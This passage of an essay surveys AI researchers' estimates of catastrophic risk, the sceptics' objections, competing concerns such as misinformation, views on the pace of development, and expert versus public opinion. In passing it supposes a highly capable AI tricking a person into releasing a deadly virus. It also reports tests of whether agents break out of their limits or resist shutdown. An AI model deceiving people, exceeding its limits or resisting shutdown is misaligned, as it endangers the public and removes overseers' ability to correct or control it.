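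These figures can't be averaged or ranked, because Williams's 70% depends on nobody intervening and Irving's 50% might cover a century. They also come from people who chose to speak in the same few weeks, so they are weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks. But some of these people have seen unreleased systems that most academics have not. The December 2024 survey probably included too few people with that access, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

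The concern affected what company leaders said. Altman said he was open to slowing OpenAI's pace, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and for outside evaluators.

### Those who disagree, and those with other worries

Some researchers were unmoved by the warnings. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. She compared predictions of extinction that can't be falsified to religious arguments. Samuel had made a similar complaint about Norbert Wiener.

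Her objection is strong against a bare percentage, since the world's survival is consistent with a 10% risk and even a 70% one. It is weaker against the separate steps of the argument, because researchers can test whether agents break out of their limits or resist shutdown, and some of the results have been worrying.

The article's other dispute is over how software could kill people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagined a far more intelligent system tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a virus to building with Lego without instructions. The order, temperature and environment all have to be right, and he said drug design would be easy if that weren't so. Xing gives a good reason to doubt that a clever design is enough. Larsen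 could answer that he is assuming a system much better at such work than any biologist, but then his argument depends mostly on that assumption.

Yann LeCun remains the best-known sceptic among AI's founders. He expects that machines will not want to dominate, and Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%.

Many more researchers accept that there is some risk of catastrophe but worry more about other things. In the December 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, 83% considered the spread of false information through AI to be of substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% were as worried about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, about authoritarian control and about inequality. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals, the closest of these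 scenarios to rebellion.

Researchers mention extinction even less when the question is more open. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is probably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which, as AI Impacts points out, had a response rate of 4%. The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of disaster in the coming decades and still worry more about fake videos day to day.

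Researchers who see a risk also disagree on what to do about it. In December 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it developed at the current speed. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9% in a year.

A newer poll suggests a further shift. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years,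 and another 33% somewhat plausible. Yet most thought the greatest dangers lay in how people would use AI, and nearly half expected its long-term effect to be good.

A survey of 103 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points even if the sample is random, and this sample may not have been. Cybernews also ran the survey a month after Coxon's resignation, when the subject was constantly in the news.

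### Researchers and the public

The American public is gloomier about AI than experts are. When the Pew Research Center asked both groups in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults, according to Portfolio.

The public also expects less from AI than experts do. When the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the same questions to both groups, the public predicted less progress in 71% of cases. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10%.

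This is an odd combination if people mainly fear a machine powerful enough to take over, because they ought to expect rapid progress. It makes more sense if they fear harm that mediocre AI can do, such as taking people's jobs or filling the internet with lies. Neither comparison shows which dangers people had in mind. In the 2024 survey, researchers worried most about false information, and most British respondents to the British Science Association's survey feared for jobs, but the two surveys differed in their questions, countries and years.
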